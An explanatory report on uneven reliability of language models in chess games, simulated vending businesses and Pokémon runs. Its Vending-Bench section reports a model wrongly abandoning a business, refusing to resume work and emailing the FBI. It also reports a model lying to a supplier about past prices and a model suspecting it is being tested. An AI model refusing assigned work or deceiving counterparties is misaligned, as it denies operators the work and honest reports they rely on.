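# Why language models play well and then blunder: uneven reliability in games and other long tasks

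## What uneven play is and how a blunder is defined

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often carry out a long task competently for many steps and then make a serious, unforced error. In chess, for example, a model playing White might make thirty sensible moves, bringing out its pieces, castling and winning a knight, and then put its queen on a square where a pawn can take it. Someone who saw only that last move would wonder whether the model knew the rules, even though the first thirty looked like the work of a decent player.

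Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model plays well and then blunders. The model may have a small chance of error at every move, which makes an error likely eventually. It may rely on recalling familiar positions from its training text and blunder when the game reaches unfamiliar ones, or it may lose track of where the pieces are. Earlier errors may make later ones more likely. Or the position where it blunders may be harder than it looks. Choosing between these explanations requires an exact definition of a serious error and some idea of how often chance alone would produce this pattern.

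### How a language model plays

A language model reads text and produces more, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually picks each token with some randomness, so the same model can choose different moves in the same position. To play chess, it needs a written description of the game, as a list of the moves so far, a board drawn in characters, or FEN, a one-line code for the position. It replies with a move, such as "e2e4" for moving a pawn from e2 to e4.

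A harness is the program that shows the model the position and passes on its moves. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that opens a new conversation at each ply (one move by one side; a chess "move" is two plies). It offers the model three actions: ask for the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. The model has three attempts at each turn of the conversation to produce a valid action, and ten turns to make its move. If it runs out of either, it loses the game. The model can therefore try again after an illegal move, but it cannot take back a legal move, however bad.

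These details change the results a good deal. Against an opponent that picked legal moves at random, OpenAI's o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scored 73% (counting a draw as half a win) when it had to ask for the board and the legal moves, and 97% when the harness put both in the prompt. Without any list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell from 62% to 37%, while o4-mini rose from 73% to 87%. These models date from 2025 and each figure rests on 30 games, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a score in such a test depends on both the model and the harness. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes some harnesses that only reject illegal moves and ask again, and others whose code chooses every move without calling the model during the game, so that any blunder comes from the code.

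A model's context is the text it can read when it produces its next output. If a harness keeps the whole game in one conversation, the context includes the model's own earlier moves and comments, so a mistake on move 10 is still there on move 30. In LLM Chess, the model sees no earlier moves by default, so reading its own past errors can hardly explain a blunder there.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out working before it answers. In chess, the working might compare a few candidate moves and the replies to them. Chess engines work very differently. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) contrasts engines such as Stockfish, which evaluate millions of positions a second, with language models, which rely on pattern recognition to narrow the search. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, also reported in February 2026 that the Gemini 3 models played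 much better than the Gemini 2.5 generation, so results from 2025 are weak evidence of how strong current models are.

### Weakness, jaggedness and unevenness

People often run together three ways in which a model can disappoint.

A weak player plays badly throughout a game, so no particular blunder needs a special explanation. In LLM Chess, GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on nearly a third of its moves.

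Jaggedness means doing well at some tasks and badly at others that look no harder to a person. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *THE ILLUSION OF DIMINISHING RETURNS*, credit the phrase "jagged frontier" to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The gaps have moved since then. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of hard assignments and concluded that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". One assignment was to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's demanding 1941 literature course. Mollick found no major errors in the result, but the first version was dull, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the comments on the poems' rhythm and wording ignored what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes but found none of them on its own. Mollick was not sure whether to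 blame the model's taste, its ability or the instructions. Although these are one experienced user's impressions rather than a measurement, they are a useful guide to what "jagged" means in late 2026.

This report is about unevenness between the steps of a single task. The model, the rules and the goal stay the same, but the model does well at step 30 and disastrously at step 31. Jaggedness can explain why a model writes good code and poor literary criticism, but not why it gives away its queen in the middle of a good game, unless that position was in effect a different task from the one before it and much harder for the model. Mollick's trials mostly don't test for this kind of failure. Fable 5.2 drew up a business plan that would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had written it, but Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business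 month after month.

### From centipawns to blunders

Games are convenient for studying uneven play because an engine can grade every move. Engines score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +300 means an advantage of three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop.

Raw centipawns are a poor measure of error, as Lichess, a chess website, explains. Losing 300 of them in a level game is a disaster, while losing 300 in a game that is already won makes almost no difference. Lichess therefore converts the score into an estimated chance of winning:

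Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The curve passes through 50% at a score of zero, where it is steepest, and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Lichess bases it on games between strong players, rated 2300. Win% is an estimate of how such players would fare from the position, so a language model that plays someone much weaker or stronger may have different prospects.

Kolasani and colleagues compare Win% before and after each move. They call a drop of at least 10 points an inaccuracy, at least 20 a mistake and at least 30 a blunder. If a player's score falls from +300 to −500 in one move, Win% drops from about 75 to 14, and the 61-point loss makes the move a blunder. A fall from +1500 to +900 loses six pawns' worth of advantage, more than the value of a rook, but it doesn't count as even an inaccuracy because Win% drops only from 99.6 to 96.5.

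Kolasani and colleagues say they took the cutoffs from Lichess, but the two definitions of a blunder seem to differ. Players in a Lichess forum thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, quote an older version of the site's source code that sets the cutoffs at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0.3 equals only 15 points of Win%. A move must therefore lose twice as much Win% to count as a blunder in LLM Chess. From a level position, that is a loss of about 377 centipawns, compared with about 168 under the Lichess code. From here on, "blunder" means a drop of 30 points or more, so blunder counts from Lichess's own analysis pages are not comparable with those given here.

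Under this definition, a player whose Win% is already below 30 (a deficit of more than about 230 centipawns) cannot blunder, because there are fewer than 30 points left to lose. Hopeless positions can therefore lower a bad player's blunder rate. Blunder counts also miss slow collapses. A player can go from a level game to a lost one through a series of drops of 8 or 9 points, none of them large enough to be labeled.

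A blunder also doesn't have to be an unforced error, a serious mistake made when an adequate alternative was available and not hard to find. An engine can grade a move, but Lichess points out that it cannot measure how hard the better move was to find. In a human game from *Blunders, mistakes, and inaccuracies*, a post on the Lichess blog, Black moved a rook out of a bishop's line of attack, and the engine's evaluation went from 4.7 pawns in Black's favour to 0.9 in White's. By the formula, Black's Win% dropped from 85 to 42, so the move was a blunder. But the better move was a rook sacrifice whose point lay several moves ahead, and plenty of decent players would miss it. Later, White left a queen where Black could simply take it, and Black, with seconds on the clock, failed to notice. The capture was far easier to find than the sacrifice, but Black was still 5.1 pawns ahead after missing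 it, so the oversight lowered Black's Win% by at most 13 points and would rank as an inaccuracy in LLM Chess.

### The constant-error baseline

The constant-error baseline is the simplest estimate of how often a good player would lose a game through bad luck alone. It assumes that every step fails with the same probability, whatever happened before, and that a single failure loses the game. If each step succeeds with probability p, then n steps in a row succeed with probability pⁿ.

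If a player blunders on 2% of moves, the chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one. The chance of exactly one is 36%, and of two or more only 19%, so about two thirds of the games with any blunder contain just one. The baseline therefore predicts many games that are mostly sound with a single disaster. The player need not have changed at the moment of the disaster, so one such game, however absurd the losing move, is no evidence of a special mechanism.

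The same assumption gives the length of task a model can complete at a chosen rate of success. Setting pⁿ equal to that rate, s, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the model gets each step right with probability p, it has even odds of completing 69 steps when p = 0.99 and 693 steps when p = 0.999. For a 90% chance of success, these lengths fall to about 10 and 105 steps.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used it in a 2023 keynote, *Objective-Driven AI*, to argue that language models could not become reliable, according to notes on the talk. In a later lecture with the same title, LeCun (2024) defined e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer grows.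 LeCun called this "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he was still describing such models as doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Sinha and colleagues start from the same algebra but draw the hopeful conclusion that when p is already high, a small gain in accuracy per step greatly increases the length of task a model can complete, as the jump from 69 steps to 693 shows.

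The dispute over the error-compounding argument is about its assumptions, not its algebra, as Miranda (2026) explains in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The argument assumes that errors are independent, with the same probability at every step, and that a model never recovers from an error. LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

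The assumption of no recovery is the weaker of the two when the steps are tokens. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, pointed out that a model can correct a wrong answer later in its working, so the chance of ending up wrong can fall as the text gets longer. The commenter allowed that models might still fail for some other reason. Kolasani and colleagues' results support the objection, since reasoning models generally scored better at chess when they wrote more before moving. If errors were permanent, extra working could only do harm. With a fatal error rate of 0.1% per token, fewer than one in 20,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would be correct.

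Miranda suggests comparing the baseline with a model that allows for recovery. At each step, a system that is on track goes off track with probability e, and a system that is off track returns with probability r. The chance of being on track then settles at r / (e + r) instead of falling to zero. If e is 1% and r is 10%, it settles at about 91%. With the same e and no recovery, it would be 37% after 100 steps.

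Chess moves lie somewhere between these two cases. A player cannot take back a legal move, so a lost queen stays lost. But the opponent may fail to punish the error, as Black did by not taking the queen in the Lichess game, or may blunder in turn. The damage a blunder does therefore depends on the opponent, and an engine punishes far more blunders than a player that moves at random.

Independence is easier to check, because it implies that a player who has made 40 moves without a blunder faces the same risk on the next move as on the first. If the risk rises as a game goes on, or jumps after an earlier error or in unfamiliar positions, the baseline doesn't fully describe how the player fails. On tasks other than games, researchers can look for similar changes in the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far.

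## Chess games that models threw away

Much of what people say about models that play well and then blunder comes from a handful of published games. Anyone can replay these games and find the losing move. The players and commentators who described them mostly judged blunders by eye instead of calculating Win%, so their labels are looser than the 30-point definition.

### An unsound sacrifice in 2023

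*Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) described games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model OpenAI had released a few days earlier. Carlini's program gave the model the moves so far in the format chess databases use, under a heading naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, and took the model's continuation as its move. Without writing out any reasoning, the model beat Carlini, a casual player, and made at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal.

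Carlini picked out one game, which a coworker won, because the model seemed to play it like a human. The model had White and reached a strong position. On move 21, its rook captured on g5 and gave check (21.Rxg5+). This gave up the rook for an attack on Black's king that looked threatening but didn't work.

This model might blunder like a human because it was trained to continue text, and a likely continuation isn't always a good move. Carlini suspected that it usually played well because most of the games people post online are high-quality. But when Carlini started a game with a joke opening, in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model replied with the same terrible move for Black, as human opponents often do. People also sacrifice rooks for attacks that fail, so a model that imitates them will sometimes do so too, even if it tracks every piece correctly. Because it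 wrote out no working, the model also had little chance to check where the attack led.

Carlini also tested the model on several thousand puzzles from Lichess games. It solved one rated 2600 with a queen capture that looked losing, but failed another by pushing the wrong pawn when the right pawn move was obvious. When Carlini led up to the same positions through legal but absurd sequences of moves, the model did only half as well. Carlini suggested that the strange moves may have led the model to imitate weak players, or that they may have confused its internal picture of the board. Either way, how well the model played a position depended on the moves that led to it, and Carlini had never seen this in another chess program.

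### The Kaggle exhibition of August 2025

The games that made this kind of failure famous were played on August 5–7, 2025, at an exhibition held by Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, to launch Game Arena, where models compete at games. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) announced eight entrants, which were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi k2. All were general-purpose models, and the organizers seeded them in a knockout using preliminary test matches.

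*Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, a page from the chess app Take Take Take, which covered the event, describes matches of up to four games in which the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced, but the models often kept playing after a match was decided. Google DeepMind's harness gave a model four attempts each turn to make a legal move, and a model that failed all four lost the game.

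*Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (Pinhata, 2025), a report for Chess.com, describes four quarterfinals that all ended 4–0 but had very different games. Kimi k2 lost every game to o3 within eight moves because it ran out of attempts. It played good moves while it followed known openings, but after that it sometimes misread the position and sometimes knew where the pieces stood but not how they moved. Pinhata thought DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini began their games like strong players and then made strings of blunders. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Opus, but in one game it left several pieces where its opponent could take them. It still won, because it had two queens and an advantage worth 32 pawns. Those losses were probably not blunders by the definition used here, since they can hardly have changed its chance of winning.

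Grok 4 was the most impressive model that day. It beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and seemed to spot and capture undefended pieces on purpose. Pinhata wrote that language models struggle to picture the whole board, understand how pieces interact, and make legal moves, but that Grok 4 had so far shown none of these weaknesses.

That judgment rested on four games against an opponent that kept losing pieces, and Grok's play the next day contradicted it. In the semifinal against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok's blunders gave Gemini an early lead, according to Sportsermon's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament Semifinals Recap*, a secondhand account. Grok recovered, and the match went to an Armageddon game, a tiebreak in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Gemini lost its queen in the endgame, and Grok advanced to the final. Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena* gives the score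 as 3–2. In the other semifinal, o3 beat o4-mini 4–0.

o3 then won the final 4–0, in games of 35, 30, 28 and 54 moves, according to MoneyOval's *How did o3 blank Grok 4-0 in AI chess?*. In the first game Grok gave up a bishop early and then began trading pieces, as TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* describes. Trading usually helps the side that is ahead, so it made the lost bishop matter more.

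In the second game, Grok captured the wrong pawn with its queen, and o3 trapped the queen. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, groaned at "the combination of knight g4 and queen a2" while commentating for Take Take Take, according to Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen grills Elon Musk's Grok 4 as OpenAI’s o3 crushes it* (2025). In the third game, Grok built a solid position, but it collapsed in the middlegame.

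### How o3 lost its queen and won it back

The fourth game is the most instructive because both models blundered, and the one that blundered first won. Take Take Take published all the moves and any reasoning the models gave for them.

o3 had White. For ten moves the two models followed a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence, the opening that begins 1.e4 c5, and neither lost anything. White's queen then stood on f3 with a rook behind it on h1. Both were on the long diagonal that runs from h1 to a8, but White's own pawn on e4 blocked the way.

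On move 11, o3 pushed this pawn to e5. The pawn now attacked a knight, but it no longer blocked the diagonal. Grok replied 11...Bb7 (the dots mark a move by Black), attacking the queen along the diagonal with a bishop. If the queen moved off the diagonal, the bishop would attack the rook. o3 could have moved the queen and accepted the loss of the rook. Instead it played 12.Bg2, putting a bishop between the queen and the rook. This protected the rook and defended the queen, but defending a queen against a bishop does little good, because the queen is worth much more. Grok took the queen, and o3 took the bishop in return.

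Players usually count a queen as nine pawns and a bishop as three, so White was now six pawns behind. If an engine's evaluation matched that count, White's Win% would have fallen from 50 to about 10, a drop well past the cutoff for a blunder.

Grok gave the advantage back four moves later. After some exchanges, o3's pawn captured on d6, attacking Black's king on e7 and queen on c7. Grok could take the pawn with either piece. It used the queen, and o3 replied 17.Nf5+, attacking the king and queen with the knight. Grok had to move its king, and o3 took the queen for the knight. If the king had taken the pawn, the queen would have stayed on c7, out of reach of a knight on f5. Material was level again, so by the same rough count Grok had lost about 40 points of Win%.

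o3 soon won a pawn and reached an ending with a rook and pawns on each side. On move 44, Grok's rook captured a pawn that o3's rook was defending, which left Grok with only a king and a pawn. This looks as bad as losing the queen, but Grok was already losing, so it may not have had 30 points of Win% left to lose. o3 promoted a pawn and gave checkmate on move 54.

The models' comments don't explain the decisive errors, because the published record has only the moves for 11.e5, 12.Bg2 and Grok's capture with the queen. On move 13, with the queen gone, o3 correctly worked out that recapturing would leave it six points behind instead of nine. So it could assess the damage one move after causing it, but this doesn't show whether it had looked at Grok's threat beforehand. Comments can also be wrong when the move is fine. Castling on move 9 was normal, but o3 said it would put a rook on the d-file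 opposite Black's queen, which was actually on the c-file.

### What the commentators made of it

Carlsen compared Grok to a club player who has "learned theory and literally nothing else". TechRadar reports that he rated Grok at about 800, slightly above a beginner, and o3 at about 1200, mid-range for a hobby player. He thought Grok made recognizable chess moves that "just came at the wrong time and in weird sequences".

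In *LLM chess*, a column for *The Spectator*, McShane (2025) made a similar guess about language models in general, suggesting that their openings often make sense because the models are repeating what they have read, and that the serious errors come later. The fourth game fits this view, since o3's 11.e5 was the first move that McShane marked as an error. But the game would also fit a player who finds openings easy because they contain few direct threats. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing models on altered positions, but not by relying on a commentator's impression.

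If Carlsen's estimate is about right, Grok's openings are harder to explain than its blunders. People rated 800 often lose pieces, but few of them can play ten moves of a sharp Sicilian. A single rating describes Grok badly because it is too low for the opening and perhaps too high for the rest of the game. Spectators who judge the model's strength by its opening will find the later blunders baffling.

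The commentators also overstated the difference between the finalists. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* quotes the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura as saying on a livestream, "Grok made so many mistakes in these games, but OpenAI did not". But OpenAI's o3 gave away its queen in the fourth game, and Grok did not take advantage.

Reports give accuracy figures of 90.8% for o3 and 80.2% for Grok, but disagree about which games they cover. MoneyOval applies them to the final, which had four games. ITC.ua, a technology site that cites Cybernews, describes o3's figure as an average over 12 games. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* confirms that o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, so it played exactly 12 games in the whole event. The o3 figure therefore almost certainly covers the whole event, and Grok's probably does too.

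These figures can't show how accurately either model played in the final, the match people use them to explain. A third of o3's games were Kimi k2 forfeits that ended within eight moves, while o3 was still in the opening, where models play best. The two models also faced different opponents on the way to the final.

### Games by newer models

OpenAI announced GPT-5 hours after the final, and people soon published games against it. *The Duel With The AI*, a Chess.com post by GavinTheKing668, describes a win against ChatGPT 5. ChatGPT played Black and held on until move 27, when it moved its queen to d7 and lost a bishop. It then tried illegal moves, lost its queen and kept attempting the same impossible knight move, which its opponent took as a resignation on move 33. It attempted seven illegal moves in all. Chess.com's software still gave ChatGPT an accuracy of 74%, against 85% for the human,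 and estimated that it had played at a 1600 level. Accuracy is averaged over the whole game, so it barely reflects a collapse confined to the last few moves.

The collapse has several possible causes. ChatGPT may already have lost track of the board when it played 27...Qd7, in which case the lost bishop and the illegal moves had the same cause. Or losing the bishop may have led to a kind of position it handled badly. If the whole game took place in one chat, its failed attempts were also in its context and may have led to more.

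Models from 2026 have played both good and bad games. chessbenchllm, an online collection of more than 6,000 games, lists two that Claude Opus 4.6 played on March 5, 2026 against a program that moves at random, with the same color and model setting. Claude gave checkmate in 19 moves in one game and forfeited the other on move 16 after two illegal moves. The win shows that Claude clearly knows how the pieces move, so ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation for the forfeit. The forfeit also isn't a blunder in the sense used here, because an illegal move never reaches the board and has no effect on Win%. A more forgiving harness might have let Claude try again and win.

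On the same day, Gemini 3.1 Pro checkmated Maia-1900 in 30 moves without attempting an illegal move. Maia-1900 is a chess program trained to play like people rated about 1900, far above the 1200 rating that Carlsen gave o3. At the same high setting, Gemini won one game and drew another against a version of itself on a medium setting.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super did much worse. In *Nemotron 3 Super 120B vs Stockfish 1400*, Vario began testing it against increasingly strong versions of the Stockfish engine, but stopped after one game. Stockfish, limited to a rating of 1400, checkmated it in 40 moves. Nemotron made eight illegal attempts, and only 65% of its attempts were legal. It averaged almost 13 minutes per move and produced 586,000 tokens of reasoning over the game, so too little reasoning can't have been the problem. Because so many of its attempts were illegal, the game is a better example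 of weak play than of uneven play.

### Why stories favor late blunders

People publish games that surprise or amuse them. Carlini chose the rook sacrifice because it seemed human, while nobody has looked at millions of uneventful moves by other models. The exhibition matches were also selected. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* says "We selected a sample" but doesn't explain how. It adds that the proper rankings would come from over a hundred matches between every pair of models.

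Selecting which games to report can make a player seem to get worse as a game goes on. Suppose a player blunders on 5% of moves, with the same risk on each. The chance of making 20 moves without a blunder is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of at least one blunder in the 20 moves after that is 64%. About 23 of every 100 long games will therefore contain 20 clean moves followed by a blunder within the next 20. Someone who collects those 23 games, and treats games with a blunder on move 3 as examples of a model that can't play chess, will probably conclude that the player starts well and then deteriorates, although its risk never changed.

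Blunders also seem to come late because they tend to end the game. A player who loses a queen to a competent opponent usually loses the game soon afterwards, so the blunder falls near the end whether it happened on move 15 or move 50. The fourth game of the final is an exception only because Grok also blundered. If Grok had taken the pawn on d6 with its king and gone on to win, 12.Bg2 would be the famous blunder of that game, and o3 would be the model that played ten good moves and then gave away its queen.

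Four games are also too few to say much about either finalist. If two players are equally strong and never draw, one of them will win a four-game match 4–0 one time in eight. Because Grok had won its quarterfinal 4–0, observers expected it to play much better than it did two days later.

The main thing missing from these cases is a comparison with human players. Calling a blunder inexplicable implies that a person who played the first 20 moves as well as the model did would not have made it, and none of these reports includes a test of that. A proper test would give players of various ratings the position before 12.Bg2, with no hint that anything was wrong, and count how many lost the queen.

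## Collapses in other long games and simulated businesses

Many tasks other than chess run for hundreds or thousands of steps and leave room to repair a mistake. The models of early 2025 often held up no better on these tasks, which suggests that they seem brittle in chess not only because the game is so unforgiving. Some reacted to a small setback by abandoning a simulated business that they could easily have saved.

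### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a vending machine business, a long job made of easy steps. The model starts each run with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders products by email and waits a few days for them to reach its storage. It then gives written instructions to a second AI agent, which can stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash.

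GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about the companies. The simulation calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. Most actions take between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the model running the business can skip to the next morning.

The harness shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history and provides a scratchpad and two databases for notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the business can't pay its fee for 10 days in a row. The score is the final net worth, which counts cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

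Backlund and Petersson ran most models five times. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218, while a person who tried the job once, for five hours, made $844. In its best run, Sonnet kept track of its stock and average daily sales, and it noticed that it sold more at weekends, which the person had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476.

Only three of Sonnet's five runs made a profit, so those three must have averaged at least $3,300, about four times what the person made. OpenAI's o3-mini came second among the models with an average of $907, and its worst run ended with $369. The experiment included only one human run, so it can't show how often people would fail at the same job, although the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

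### From a late delivery to an abandoned business

Most of the collapses began when a model treated an order as delivered as soon as its expected arrival date came. The wholesaler gave this date in its confirmation email, but deliveries could arrive later in the day. A model that tried to restock the machine in the morning therefore got an error message. It only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery, or check the storage again later.

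In its shortest run, Sonnet made this mistake and never managed to stock the machine. It also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after 10 days without sales, when the actual condition was 10 days without paying the fee. By message 190, it was searching for emergency contacts. It then emailed a nonexistent executive team about a "critical system failure", and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

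The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. Sonnet treated the fee as theft and, at message 359, addressed a report to the FBI's cybercrime division. Whenever a model stops using its tools, the harness prompts it to continue its mission. Sonnet refused at message 391, declaring "The business is dead", and in later replies it cited federal law and the laws of physics. In one reply, it counted $24 stolen and $476 still "under attack". The run continued to message 1,076, so Sonnet spent nearly two thirds of it refusing to work.

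The first mistake was minor, and $476 would have covered the fee for another 238 days. The serious error was acting on a dramatic explanation before checking a simple one. After that, ordinary events seemed to confirm Sonnet's false belief. It thought the business no longer existed, so a routine charge looked like a crime. Sonnet's own alarmed messages may also have made further errors more likely, an effect called self-conditioning, but we can't separate that from the effect of the original false belief using a single transcript.

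Other models reacted differently to similar delivery problems. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the wholesaler of keeping its money. It threatened legal action every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

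Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the few to recover. It declared the business a failure at message 245 and later began writing a story about its own misery. Around message 1,081, it found that a delivery email was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It requested another restock and made some sales, after losing more than 800 messages to the misunderstanding.

### Whether a full context causes the collapse

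Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models between the day a model's history reached its 30,000-token limit and the day its sales stopped. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before that point and Gemini 2.0 Pro 86 days before. If models collapsed because their context filled up, the two dates should be close together.

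This correlation is weak evidence because it depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, the correlation rises to 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and minimum scores are also identical to the cent, which suggests it completed only one run. But even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full context causes failure. A model that sends few messages per simulated day will tend to reach both dates later, whether or not one causes the other.

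Haiku usually failed while it still had room in its context, so a model can collapse before its context is full. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with context limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with higher limits. A longer context may therefore do some harm, but reaching the limit doesn't seem to trigger collapses.

### Do models of 2026 still collapse?

The company Andon Labs followed its original test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. According to slides published by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2026), a run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for typical coding benchmarks.

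In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. In the original test, every model had become much less active after about 120 days.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The misconduct it describes is mostly dishonesty rather than confusion. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those lower amounts. It could hardly have done this if it had lost track of its business. Andon Labs also notes that "Models misremember prices all the time", so smaller errors remain common even in runs that make plenty of money.

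Some scores are still terrible. Grok 4.3, an earlier model, averaged just $35, little better than a model that did nothing, which would run out of money after 250 days. The average doesn't show whether Grok abandoned a working business, never got one started or made bad purchases.

Claude Fable 5.2 was too cautious all year, which is a weakness but not a collapse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model suspected throughout that it was being tested and even recalled details of how the original paper modeled demand. It took a supplier's closure for a trap and a customer's complaint for a test question. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th.

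*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five recent models the bigger job of running 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. All 15 runs, three for each model, ended with more than they started with. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000 yuan, but the other four models did worse than a simple set of stocking rules, which made 211,000. In 13 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Conditions and stock levels also changed over that time, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the models' decisions got worse.

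One incident closely resembles Sonnet's failed restocking in 2025. On day 170, Kimi K3 requested 49 transfers of stock to its machines, and the system rejected all of them because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. Kimi ended the day and waited for the next delivery, which is what Sonnet should have done.

The models in AutoVend were better at recovering from an error than at avoiding a repeat. GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests for four units of a product when only three were left. It corrected the mistake, then made the same four requests five days later and corrected them again. In another run, Kimi bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. The last bundle included 80 units of a product when the warehouse already held 2,158.

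These results suggest that the best models of 2026 collapse much less often than earlier models, but the tests are too small to rule out collapses. Even if 18% of runs collapsed, a set of 15 would contain no collapses about 5% of the time.

Andon Labs has since tried the same idea with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money in 77 hours, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The losses on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* range from $18 to $503. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least on average but sold nothing. Most new businesses would probably lose money in their first three days, so these losses are weak evidence of whether the models can keep a business running.

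### Pokémon, poker and Werewolf

In *Pokémon Blue*, the player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures and fights a series of battles. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a harness that independent developer Joel Zhang built for the game. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game in 813 hours while Zhang was still adjusting the harness, and finished it again in about 406 hours after he stopped changing it.

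Gemini played worse when its team was in danger. When the creatures were low on health, its written reasoning repeatedly mentioned the need to heal them or escape, and it stopped using its route-planning tool for long stretches. It also spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard, although the tea appears only in later remakes of the game. It recovered from these errors well enough to finish.

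In Anthropic's 2025 livestream *Claude Plays Pokémon*, Claude got stuck in a cave and deliberately let its whole team faint, expecting to wake up in the town on the other side. The game instead returns a defeated player to the last healing center they used. Claude lost ground, but it kept its team and could try the cave again.

To make long runs possible, Zhang's harness gave Gemini information from the game's memory along with a screenshot, and kept a map of every square Gemini had seen. After every 100 turns it replaced the record of recent actions with a summary, and after every 1,000 it condensed the summaries. Another instance of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns and tried to point out hallucinations. Without summaries, a long history could be a problem, because Gemini tended to repeat old actions once its context passed about 100,000 tokens. But summaries can preserve mistakes.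 If a false goal such as finding the tea gets into a summary, the model will keep reading it long after the original error has left its context.

The model still mattered a great deal. With the same harness, different Gemini models progressed at very different speeds.

Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. The poker game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players compete and can bet all their chips at once. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them by talking and voting over several rounds. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf rankings and could notice when a player's votes contradicted their public claims. This is evidence of skill, but the announcement describes no individual blunders or recoveries that would help readers judge the models' reliability.

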